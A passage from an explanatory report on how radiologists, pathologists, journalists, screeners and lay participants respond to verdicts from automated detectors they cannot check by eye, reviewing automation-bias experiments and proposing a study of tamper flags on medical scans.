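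Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, describe the difficulty of a check as the number of steps needed to gather, transform, interpret and use information. They also think the weakest condition limits how well someone can verify an output so, on their view, a clear audit log isn't enough if the radiologist can't read it or has only two minutes per scan. They conclude that people can't play a meaningful part in an automated decision unless they can verify the machine's output. This seems right for individual decisions, though someone who can't verify any single flag may still be able to measure how well the detector performs overall.

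### Setting the detector for the person

The detector's threshold also affects how well the detector and the person perform together. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the two as noisy sources of information whose errors partly overlap. Designers usually choose the threshold that works best for the detector alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold isn't the best one for the pair, and that taking the person's workload into account could improve the pair's performance a lot.

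To see why, suppose that our hospital can investigate only 20 flags. At the original setting, it would pick 20 of the 109 and find about 1.7 altered scans. If a stricter threshold cut sensitivity to 80% and the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the detector would raise about 18 flags, eight of them true, and the hospital could investigate them all. It would find more than four times as many altered scans, even though the detector's sensitivity had fallen. Security teams receive far more alerts, so they have even more reason to consider how many they can investigate.

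### Whether the pair beats the better partner

Experiments on people working with AI suggest that a radiologist paired with a detector that is better at spotting fakes would not usually outperform the detector alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI.

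Two examples from Vaccaro and colleagues come from a single set of experiments, which used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate in both tasks. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. When identifying fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. The review task is much more like judging tamper flags, because people could barely tell real reviews from fake ones.

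Overall accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison when fakes are rare. A radiologist who never suspects tampering misses every altered scan but still judges 99.9% of the 10,000 scans correctly, compared with 99.0% for the detector.

The same experiments can also be read more optimistically. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice but people got no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback they did 0.30 better, although the interval around that estimate includes zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so something else may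 explain the difference. Even if feedback is the cause, the finding is of little help to the radiologist, who rarely learns whether a flag was true.

People can also improve overall accuracy if they get only the cases they're good at. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI and paid members of the public check the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the AI scored 60.5% and a majority vote of people 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It was 91.3% when the people also saw the web evidence the AI had found, without its verdict. Showing them the verdict together with the AI's reasoning or confidence made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. In a later round, after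 the raters had practised, even the evidence alone no longer helped.

This worked because people could look things up, which gave them information the AI hadn't already used well. To copy it, a hospital would need a group of scans on which radiologists beat the detector. Crude forgeries might be such a group, if the detector is unsure about them. There may be no such group among well-made erasures.

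### When deference is rational and what remains of oversight

Full deference, meaning acting on every flag, is rational when the expert's own view of the scan barely changes the odds of tampering (a likelihood ratio close to one), no practical check is available, and the flag's predictive value is high enough given the consequences of acting on a false flag or ignoring a true one. If only the predictive value falls short, the rational policy is to ignore every flag. In both cases, the expert's judgement of the individual scan doesn't affect the decision.

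People find this hard to accept, at least in the laboratory. Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to sort factory items into intact and defective by the length of a rectangle, with a red or green light as advice. For half the students, the lengths overlapped so much that an ideal observer would have been right only about 69% of the time from length alone. The better of the two advice systems was right 87% of the time. Students in this group did worse with that system than the system did alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light.

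Douer and Meyer also measured how much the students contributed, using a method they had proposed in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). It uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The person's share of responsibility is the entropy of their action once the machine's output is known, divided by the entropy of the action beforehand. The share is zero if the output fully determines the action and one if the action has nothing to do with the output. For the students with poor information and the better system, the ideal share was 12%, but their actual share was 46%, and this made their results worse.

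The measure is useful for showing when a person has no influence, but a high score doesn't mean the influence is good. By this formula, the radiologist who dismisses half the flags at random has about 22% of the responsibility for what happens, compared with zero for one who follows every flag. Those random dismissals discard half the true detections. A hospital that counted overrides as proof of human oversight would also be treating any influence as good influence, and so would a company that counted them where one AI checks another.

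If a radiologist rationally follows every flag, a person oversees each decision in name only, because removing the radiologist would change none of the outcomes. Someone can still oversee the detector as a whole by choosing its threshold, paying for better checks and switching it off if it does more harm than good. That person needs to know how often the detector is wrong, and ordinary spot checks reveal little about its misses. If about one in 20,000 unflagged scans is altered, an audit of several hundred would almost certainly find none, even if the audit were perfect. The hospital would probably have to plant altered scans and count how many the detector catches, and it would still learn only about the kinds of fake it knew how to make.

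## Experiments in which people receive a verdict they cannot check by eye

A few experiments have given people an automated verdict on whether something is fake and measured how they responded. Most participants were students or members of the public, but some were journalists or airport security screeners. Many participants ignored the verdict. Those who followed it usually benefited, although the detector's high-confidence mistakes misled them badly.

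### How far a verdict moves people

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) is the largest of these studies, with 15,016 participants. About a third only picked the fake from a pair of videos, with no help from a detector. The other 9,492 watched ten-second clips of unknown people one at a time, knowing that half were deepfakes, and moved a slider to show how sure they were that each clip was fake or genuine. They then saw a detection model's estimate of the chance that the clip was fake, and could change their answer. The model had beaten 2,115 others in a competition and classified 40 of the 50 clips correctly.

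The main results come from 304 people recruited online, who were right 66% of the time before they saw the model's estimate and 73% afterwards. Groh and colleagues report that people and the model together did better than either alone, but this is true only when many people's answers are averaged. Individuals who had seen the estimate were still less accurate than the model, which fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found across 106 experiments.

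People mostly stuck to their first answer. They typically spent 22 seconds on it and another three deciding whether to change it, and they moved the slider in only 24% of cases. In 12% of cases, the move made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Accuracy rose by seven points overall, which implies that roughly nine or ten answers in every hundred became right and two or three became wrong.

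On the 40 clips that the model judged correctly, people's accuracy rose by an average of 10.4 points. On the other ten, it fell by 2.7 points. This small drop is weak evidence that the model's errors are harmless, because on about seven of those ten clips the model was undecided, at 50-50, and so gave people no reason to change their answers.

Confident errors did much more damage. Groh and colleagues also showed people deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, and the model gave them a 2% and 8% chance of being fake, respectively. After people saw these estimates, the share who correctly called the Kim video fake fell from 56% to 34%, and for the Putin video from 70% to 55%. Viewers had good reasons of their own to be suspicious, and might have wondered, for example, whether either man speaks English or would say such a thing. Some of them gave up a correct judgement because of the model,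 which is automation bias in the strict sense. In both cases the model wrongly cleared a fake, so the results don't show how readily people adopt a suspicion when a model flags a video.

We can use these figures to estimate the error rate above which a detector does more harm than good. If a correct verdict adds 10.4 points and a confidently wrong one subtracts 18.5 (the average of the two falls), the detector stops helping once it is wrong about 36% of the time. Two videos are too few for a firm estimate. Still, the same model was wrong or undecided on 35% of the competition's full set of 4,000 videos, so a leading detector could have come close to that threshold.

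*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* suggests that a warning label doesn't enable viewers to see the flaws for themselves by looking more closely. A warning's success may therefore depend on whether viewers trust whoever issues it, and those who don't may dismiss it as biased.

### Trust in the source

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) measured how much people trust different sources. In 2023 and 2024, they gave 87 students at the University of Osaka 30 short news articles in Japanese. People had written ten of the articles, GPT-2, an early language model, had written another ten, and the other ten began with human text that GPT-2 had continued. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student and answered again. Their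 payment depended on accuracy.

Fu and Hanaki calculated how far each student moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of zero means the student ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it completely. The average weight was 0.59 for advice from ChatGPT and 0.33 for advice from other students. At those averages, a student who first answered 40% and then received advice of 80% would move to about 64% if the advice came from ChatGPT and about 53% if it came from another student.

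Yet ChatGPT's advice was hardly more accurate than the students' estimates, with an average error of 27.9 percentage points compared with 28.1. Always answering 50% would have given an average error of 39.7. The students who saw ChatGPT's advice improved by about three points and the others by about one and a half. Fu and Hanaki attribute the larger improvement mainly to the quality of ChatGPT's advice, but a 0.2-point difference seems much too small to explain it.

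The extra weight is a more likely explanation. When two estimates are about equally good and their errors are unrelated, it is best to average them, which gives the advice a weight of about 0.5. By that standard, the students trusted ChatGPT slightly too much and each other much too little. The extra trust was harmful when the advice was bad, because poor advice from ChatGPT was less likely to improve an estimate than equally poor advice from a student.

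In 2025 Fu and Hanaki repeated the experiment with 133 other students, some of whom received advice from linguists. The students gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.55 and ChatGPT's a weight of 0.51. No linguists took part in the earlier sessions, where ChatGPT's weight was 0.59. Reliance on ChatGPT had therefore fallen from above the linguists' 2025 figure to below it, although its advice was as accurate as before. Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI detection had changed. They may be right, but the students' stated beliefs about whether AI or people would do better did not change significantly.

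In 2025 the students relied most on the linguists, whose estimates were the least accurate, with an average error of about 31 points. Fu and Hanaki don't consider this a fair test of linguists, who weren't paid for accuracy. But the students didn't know that and had no way to find out which source was better. The students became more accurate over the 30 articles, but Fu and Hanaki found no sign that their reliance on advice changed.

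A hospital that introduces a tamper detector may face the same problem. Unless its radiologists see the detector's error rates, how much they rely on it will probably depend largely on what they have heard about AI.

### When acting on a flag means accusing someone

Unlike an estimate of how much of an article is machine-written, a tamper flag can harm someone, for example by leading a hospital to suspect a technician. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) studied a verdict with similar consequences in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. They collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained an algorithm to tell them apart. Then 2,040 people each judged one statement, knowing that half of the statements were lies. These judges earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and a writer they accused of lying lost money.

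The algorithm was right 67% of the time. It flagged 81% of the lies but also 47% of the true statements, so about 37% of its flags were wrong. Judges who worked without it were right 46% of the time, no better than chance. Judges could hardly check the algorithm's verdict by rereading the statement.

The researchers divided the judges into four groups of 510. The first had no algorithm, the second saw the algorithm's verdict automatically, and the third could buy the verdict for £0.05. The fourth could also ask to buy it, but the researchers withheld it and refunded the payment.

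| Group | Accusations | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| Verdict for sale | 162 | 83 | 79 |
| Verdict for sale but withheld | 118 | 55 | 63 |

Without the algorithm, judges accused only 19% of writers even though they knew that half of the statements were lies. Showing every judge the algorithm's verdict led to 57 more accusations, and almost all of the increase was in correct ones. On this evidence, deferring to the algorithm did more good than harm, but that depends heavily on the share of lies. If only one statement in 20 had been a lie, about 92% of the accusations made by following the algorithm's flags would have been false.

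The biggest difference was between judges who had asked for the verdict and those who saw it automatically. About 31% of the judges who could buy the verdict did so, and 85% of these buyers made an accusation when it was "lie". Among judges who saw a "lie" verdict without asking, only 40% made an accusation, though this group accepted a "truth" verdict in 87% of cases. The buyers don't seem to have been more inclined to accuse in general. Judges who asked for the verdict but didn't get it made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't ask, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

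The 40% figure is probably an average of two very different groups. If 31% of the judges who were shown the verdict automatically would have bought it, and they followed it as closely as the real buyers did, then the other judges made accusations after about 20% of "lie" verdicts. That is almost the same rate as for judges who had no algorithm. Von Schenk and colleagues make a similar calculation and conclude that the other judges disregarded the verdict completely. Manzey's students split similarly when responding to alarms they couldn't check.

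Another possible explanation is that a verdict lets people shift the blame for an accusation to a machine. Von Schenk and colleagues think this is plausible but found little evidence for it. Judges who said they would feel guilty about a false accusation were no more likely than others to buy the verdict. Those who bought it tended to think the algorithm was better than the average person or themselves. The price may also have mattered. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a free verdict might attract more users who are less committed to following it.

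Hospitals could run a tamper detector on every scan or only when a radiologist requests it. If the software checks every scan, many radiologists may disregard its flags, especially if responding means reporting a colleague. Radiologists who have to request the check may treat the result as nearly final, so this arrangement could produce more deference to wrong verdicts, even though it sounds more careful.

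### Professionals under time pressure

The participants in these experiments had little to go on besides the item and the verdict. Journalists can usually do more, such as telephoning a source. In the study *Dungeons & Deepfakes*, 24 US journalists role-played breaking-news scenarios in a game inspired by Dungeons & Dragons. They had to decide how to verify a video and whether to publish the story, and they could consult DeFake, a deepfake detector the researchers had built for newsrooms. The reporter in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*, who played an early version over Zoom, describes it as a test of how well they would vet a potential bombshell.

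According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024), the journalists began with their usual methods, such as contacting established sources. They tended to turn to the detector when they ran into obstacles such as a lack of time. They were more thorough with videos that could have a large social or political impact. A few relied on the detector too much, especially when its result matched their first impression.

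This suggests the journalists were more careful with a result that contradicted what they already thought, though a few cases among 24 people can't show how much more careful. It also means a detector's errors are most dangerous when they match a journalist's hunch, because the journalist then has no obvious reason to keep checking.

The researchers later repeated the role-play with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, journalists' use of the tool depended on time pressure, the importance of the story and whether they already explicitly suspected that the video was fake. The researchers again observed automation bias, along with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

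Saniat Sohrawardi, one of the researchers, says that journalists should be able to verify any information from its context without a detector, but that this takes longer. A deadline can therefore leave a journalist without time to check a flag they could otherwise have checked. It also makes them more likely to use the detector, so journalists may consult it most when they are least able to catch its mistakes.

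*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes systems that mark possible explosive material on the X-ray image and leave the decision to the airport security screener. A screener can recognise a gun or a knife by its outline, but explosives can take almost any shape, so looking harder at the marked area may not show whether the system is right. The screener is in much the same position as the radiologist with a flagged scan, except that someone can open the bag to check.

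Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, had 122 professional screeners do a simulated version of this task with detectors that differed in reliability. When the screeners did well unaided, they were confident and the detector added little. When they did worse unaided, they were less confident, and a detector that was good at telling explosives from harmless items helped them a lot.

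The screeners followed alarms less often when fewer of the alarms were true. One detector raised an alarm for 20% of harmless bags, and 30% of its alarms were true. The screeners ignored about half of its true alarms. If such a detector caught 90% of bombs, its alarms would lead the screeners to about 45% of them.

In a real airport, ignoring an alarm that has a 30% chance of being true would be hard to justify. By the formula in the previous section, ignoring it makes sense only if missing a bomb is less than about 2.3 times as bad as searching a bag unnecessarily. Real alarms are far less likely to be true, because hardly any passengers carry bombs. If one bag in a million contained a bomb, a 20% false alarm rate would produce about 200,000 false alarms for every bomb. Searching after every alarm might still be worthwhile, since a bomb can kill everyone on board, but a screener who has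 never seen a true alarm will probably struggle to take the next one seriously.

Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are true. This fits the conclusion that someone who can't judge individual flags needs a policy for all of them. Such instructions also move the decision from the screener to whoever writes them, who can weigh the burden of searches against the danger of a bomb without passengers waiting.

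In a later experiment, the detector sometimes marked the wrong part of a bag that contained a knife. Screeners missed more knives in these bags than when the detector marked nothing. The researchers suggest that airports consider automating the response to explosives alarms or giving screeners clear instructions, instead of asking them to resolve alarms on the screen. A tamper detector that highlights the wrong region of a scan, as Pontorno's sometimes did, could likewise distract a radiologist from a real tumour.

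### The missing experiment with radiologists and pathologists

No published experiment seems to have given radiologists or pathologists a tamper detector's verdict and measured how they responded. Researchers have tested whether these specialists can spot fakes unaided and how they respond to wrong diagnostic advice. The results about diagnostic advice may not carry over to tamper verdicts, because radiologists train for years to judge diagnoses but usually have no training in judging whether a file is authentic.

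An experiment to fill this gap could use archived scans, so that no patient would be at risk. The radiologists would diagnose each scan and recommend what to do next, as they do at work, while a tamper detector ran beside the image viewer. The researchers would control the flags themselves, showing the same scan with a flag to some radiologists and without one to others. Any systematic difference between the two groups' decisions would be due to the flag. Using both genuine and altered scans would cover true flags, false alarms, misses and correct clearances.

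Most flags should be false, as they probably would be in a hospital. Each radiologist could read 100 scans, ten of them flagged, with only one of the flagged scans actually altered. One more altered scan would have no flag, to test whether radiologists are less careful when a flag is missing. A second group could receive flags that are correct nine times out of ten. The researchers would tell both groups how reliable their flags are, since otherwise they couldn't tell whether a radiologist misjudged the reliability or knew it and responded poorly.

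The radiologists would also need realistic choices, such as ignoring the flag, discarding the scan, ordering a repeat or asking for the file's history. Each choice should have a drawback. A request for the history might take ten minutes while unread scans piled up. Some radiologists would not be able to request the history. Manzey's students almost never ignored an alarm when they could check it quickly and perfectly. Comparing radiologists with and without the history would show whether they, too, rarely ignore a flag when the check is slow and may not settle the question.

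It would be better to ask radiologists only for the diagnosis and the next step, put the scans in random order, and compare radiologists who saw a flag with those who didn't. Asking for a judgement both before and after the flag, as Groh did, shows directly who changed their mind, but asking a radiologist whether a scan is authentic would make them look for tampering, which they don't normally do. Repeated questions can also change people's answers. Groh and colleagues found that their recruited participants became more likely to call any video fake as they watched more of them.

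The most useful result would compare the share of true flags that radiologists acted on with the share of false ones. If the two were equal, the radiologists' judgement of individual scans would add nothing, and the hospital could replace it with a fixed rule. If radiologists acted on a larger share of true flags, the researchers could work out whether the benefit was worth their time.

Pathologists could take part in a similar experiment with digital images of tissue slides. The laboratory normally keeps the glass slide, so pathologists, unlike radiologists, can check a doubtful image against the original under a microscope, where malware can't alter it. The experiment could measure how often they do so, and how this changes when the slide is in another building.

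Recruiting enough specialists would be the main difficulty. If 60 radiologists each saw ten flags and their 600 decisions were independent, researchers could estimate the share of flags that radiologists follow to within about four percentage points. But if each radiologist follows nearly every flag or ignores nearly every flag, as von Schenk's judges seem to have done, ten decisions from one person provide little more information than one, and the margin of error would be about 13 points. Tordjman's test of deepfake X-rays had only 17 radiologists, so an experiment large enough to settle the question would probably need many hospitals to cooperate.

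## Experiments with wrong AI advice in radiology and pathology

The closest evidence on how radiologists and pathologists would respond to a tamper flag comes from experiments that gave them wrong diagnostic advice. Many specialists who receive such advice make mistakes they would probably not have made alone. Experienced specialists make fewer of these mistakes but still make some. Specialists also reject a good deal of correct advice. In nearly all these experiments, the reader could in principle find the right answer in the image, but a radiologist often can't do so with a well-forged scan.

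### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each mammogram and believed it came from an AI, but no real AI was used. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

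| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap in the top row combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and the two can't be separated because the radiologists never graded these mammograms without a suggestion. If the inexperienced group would have got 60% right alone, for example, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder. Still, unless these radiologists would have misgraded most mammograms by themselves, the wrong suggestions must have lowered their accuracy a lot.

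Someone who copied the suggestion on all 40 mammograms would have scored 70%. If the rates in the table hold for those 40, only the very experienced radiologists did as well, scoring about 71%, while the moderately experienced scored about 64% and the inexperienced about 62%.

Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow an AI suggestion that rated a breast as more suspicious than it was. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Of the results, this one is closest to a false tamper flag, which also raises an alarm about something harmless.

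In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Sánchez therefore takes the experiment as evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, not as an estimate of how often it does so at work. That seems right, though the high error rate could bias the result in either direction. For example, radiologists who noticed several bad suggestions may have become more careful than they would be with a system that rarely fails.

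### When the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied how readers responded to real mistakes by a commercial AI product. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. Cameras tracked their eyes. The AI marked any region it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cancer-free mammograms that it marked.

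On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of them alone but only five or six with the AI. The additional misses were omission errors, which the AI caused without recommending anything.

Contrary to what we might expect, the share of falsely marked, cancer-free mammograms that a typical reader correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such mammogram, on which the AI marked three spots with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read it alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. In both kinds of case, the readers became less ready to call a woman back for more tests. Since they always read alone first,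 some of the change may have come from reading the same cases a second time.

Taib's result may differ from Dratsch's because the advice took a different form. Dratsch's radiologists saw a conclusion, while Taib's saw a mark on a particular spot, which they could inspect and dismiss. A tamper flag is more like a conclusion, even when it comes with a coloured map.

The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced search effort, and that they found changes in visual search only where the AI was wrong. But a 6% drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain why readers detected almost half as many cancers. Some readers probably looked at the cancer but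 didn't report it because the AI hadn't marked it.

Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts. They add that vendors should do this without increasing the number of prompts, because reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with none to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. A maker of tamper detectors couldn't safely follow the same advice, because experts can't recognize a false tamper flag by looking at the flagged area.

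In an editorial published with the study, Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine changes the AI's performance. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. A tamper detector's performance can also change without any update, because attackers adopt a new image generator.

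In a larger eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were better at telling the cancer cases from the rest when they had AI support. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that the 12 radiologists also spent more time looking at regions that contained real lesions. This result is compatible with Taib's because AI marks seem to draw a reader's attention, which helps when the marks are in the right place. The AI was wrong in 28 of Taib's 60 cases, a far higher share than in a working screening programme.

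### Whether a heatmap exposes the mistake

Many diagnostic products colour the areas of an image that most influenced the AI, as Pontorno's tamper detector does. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these heatmaps protect radiologists from wrong advice. Six breast radiologists assessed 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's suggested category, and then with both the category and a heatmap. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

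According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists saw half of the altered suggestions before answering and followed 36.1% of them. For the other half, they answered first, then changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases. Answering first therefore seems to have offered little protection. With heatmaps, the two figures fell to 17.8% and 17.2%.

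The heatmaps may have worked for a reason that wouldn't apply in a clinic, so this result is weaker support for them than it first appears. The researchers altered the category but, as far as the description shows, not the heatmap. A radiologist might therefore have seen a falsely raised category beside a map with little marked on it. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may well support the mistake. The radiologists had also read every mammogram twice before the heatmaps appeared, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

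In another experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed images of arms and hands to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Participants judged each image first without AI help, then after seeing a heatmap, and finally after seeing the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis with a percentage for its confidence. On images that showed an injury or disease, their average accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after the heatmap, then rose to 72% after the diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, so many of its heatmaps probably pointed to the wrong place.

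In Rainey and colleagues' study, students reported that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 32.7% of responses, and qualified radiographers in 19.3%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.3 among radiographers. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 and 14.7 points respectively. These effects are much smaller than Dratsch's, although the participants needed help. Without the AI, they answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 52% of the time, and over 40% of them took part on a mobile phone.

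Trust in the AI also declined, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified staff. The researchers never told participants the right answers, so they had presumably noticed some of the AI's mistakes themselves. Noticing mistakes is a useful defence against a poor system, but it probably wouldn't work with tamper flags, because a false flag looks the same as a true one.

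Sánchez is sceptical of heatmaps in general. They are approximations that the software calculates after making its prediction, and different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. Heatmaps may therefore increase trust without helping a doctor judge whether the prediction is correct. Pesapane similarly says that confident AI can "make an error more persuasive".

A heatmap is even less help to a radiologist in judging a tamper flag than in judging a diagnostic suggestion. When a diagnostic AI highlights a patch of healthy breast tissue, the radiologist can see that nothing is there and may reject the suggestion. But when a tamper detector highlights a patch of healthy-looking lung, a false flag looks the same as a true flag on an erased tumour. The heatmap can show the radiologist where to look without giving any reason to believe or doubt the flag, and it may still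 make the flag feel better supported.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test can give a misleading result if there are too few. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to do this for 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a real AI. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

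The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage of tumour cells, because one kind of DNA sequencing needs at least that share. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been correct without the AI switched to the wrong side of 25%, in agreement with the AI. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong switched to the correct side, also in agreement with the AI.

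By this measure, when experts changed sides while using the AI, they more often did so for the worse. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both results can be true because an estimate that improves from 70% to 60% reduces the average error without crossing the 25% line.

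To measure the AI's influence, Rosbach and colleagues adapted the weight of advice that Fu and Hanaki used with students. The original measure falls below zero if the person moves away from the advice and exceeds one if they overshoot it. The adapted version always stays between zero and one:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

An expert who first answers 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5, under both the adapted and original formulas. If the expert instead moves to 10%, the adapted formula gives 10 / (30 + 10), or 0.25, while the original gives −0.5. The adapted formula thus counts a move away from the advice as partial reliance.

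The average was 0.51. This probably overstates the AI's influence, because an expert who ignored the AI but gave a slightly different answer two weeks later would still score above zero. However, a statistical model that predicted the final answer from the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's gave a similar result, with weights of 0.55 and 0.44.

The experts seem to have been able to tell good advice from bad to some extent. In the model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this difference would appear even if the experts had ignored the AI, because a fresh look at the same image tends to produce an answer near the truth, and therefore near any AI estimate that is also close to the truth.

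The experts made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown, and their average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without it to 0.54 with it. The AI overturned 19 correct answers in each condition. In those cases, the experts' average error was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but the difference could be due to chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely. Rosbach and colleagues add that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of specimens waiting, which a countdown may not imitate well.

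Experts' reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Experts who had been more confident when working alone also relied on it slightly less.

An earlier analysis of the same task, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), found that experts followed wrong advice more closely when it resembled their own wrong answer. The journalists who tested DeFake similarly favored results that matched their first impression. The 7% figure excludes such errors because it covers only experts who were right to begin with.

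### Missed cancers and hard cases

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes with more serious consequences in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*. Eight French pathologists examined 115 slides of throat tissue with and without an AI that sorted the slides into four groups, from healthy tissue to invasive cancer. The AI also gave a heatmap and a confidence score.

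The eight pathologists made 312 readings in total of slides with invasive cancer. They missed the cancer in about 54 of these when they worked alone and in 35 with the AI, so the AI prevented more misses than it caused. The AI had also missed the cancer in 19 of the 35, but we can't attribute all 19 misses to the AI, because the pathologist had apparently found the cancer without it in only five of them.

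The 19 misses came from six slides, several of which had damaged tissue or had been cut at an awkward angle. The AI had labelled its confidence as low on all six. Two less experienced pathologists still followed it and diagnosed healthy tissue or a mild abnormality. Two specialists also got slides wrong, but they chose a severe precancerous change, which is closer to the correct diagnosis and less likely to leave a patient untreated. Across all low-confidence slides, the AI made no measurable difference to how well the pathologists agreed with the reference diagnosis, which is an argument for withholding such advice.

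The idea that wrong advice does the most harm on hard cases goes back at least to *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020). In that study, 11 pathologists tried to distinguish two kinds of liver cancer on 80 slides, with and without an AI that was right about 84% of the time. On the hardest slides, the cancer cells had lost most of their typical features.

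| Slides | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Hardest | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

The pathologists did worse than chance on the hardest slides when the AI's advice was wrong. Kiani and colleagues suggest that the pathologists relied on the AI more when they found a case difficult.

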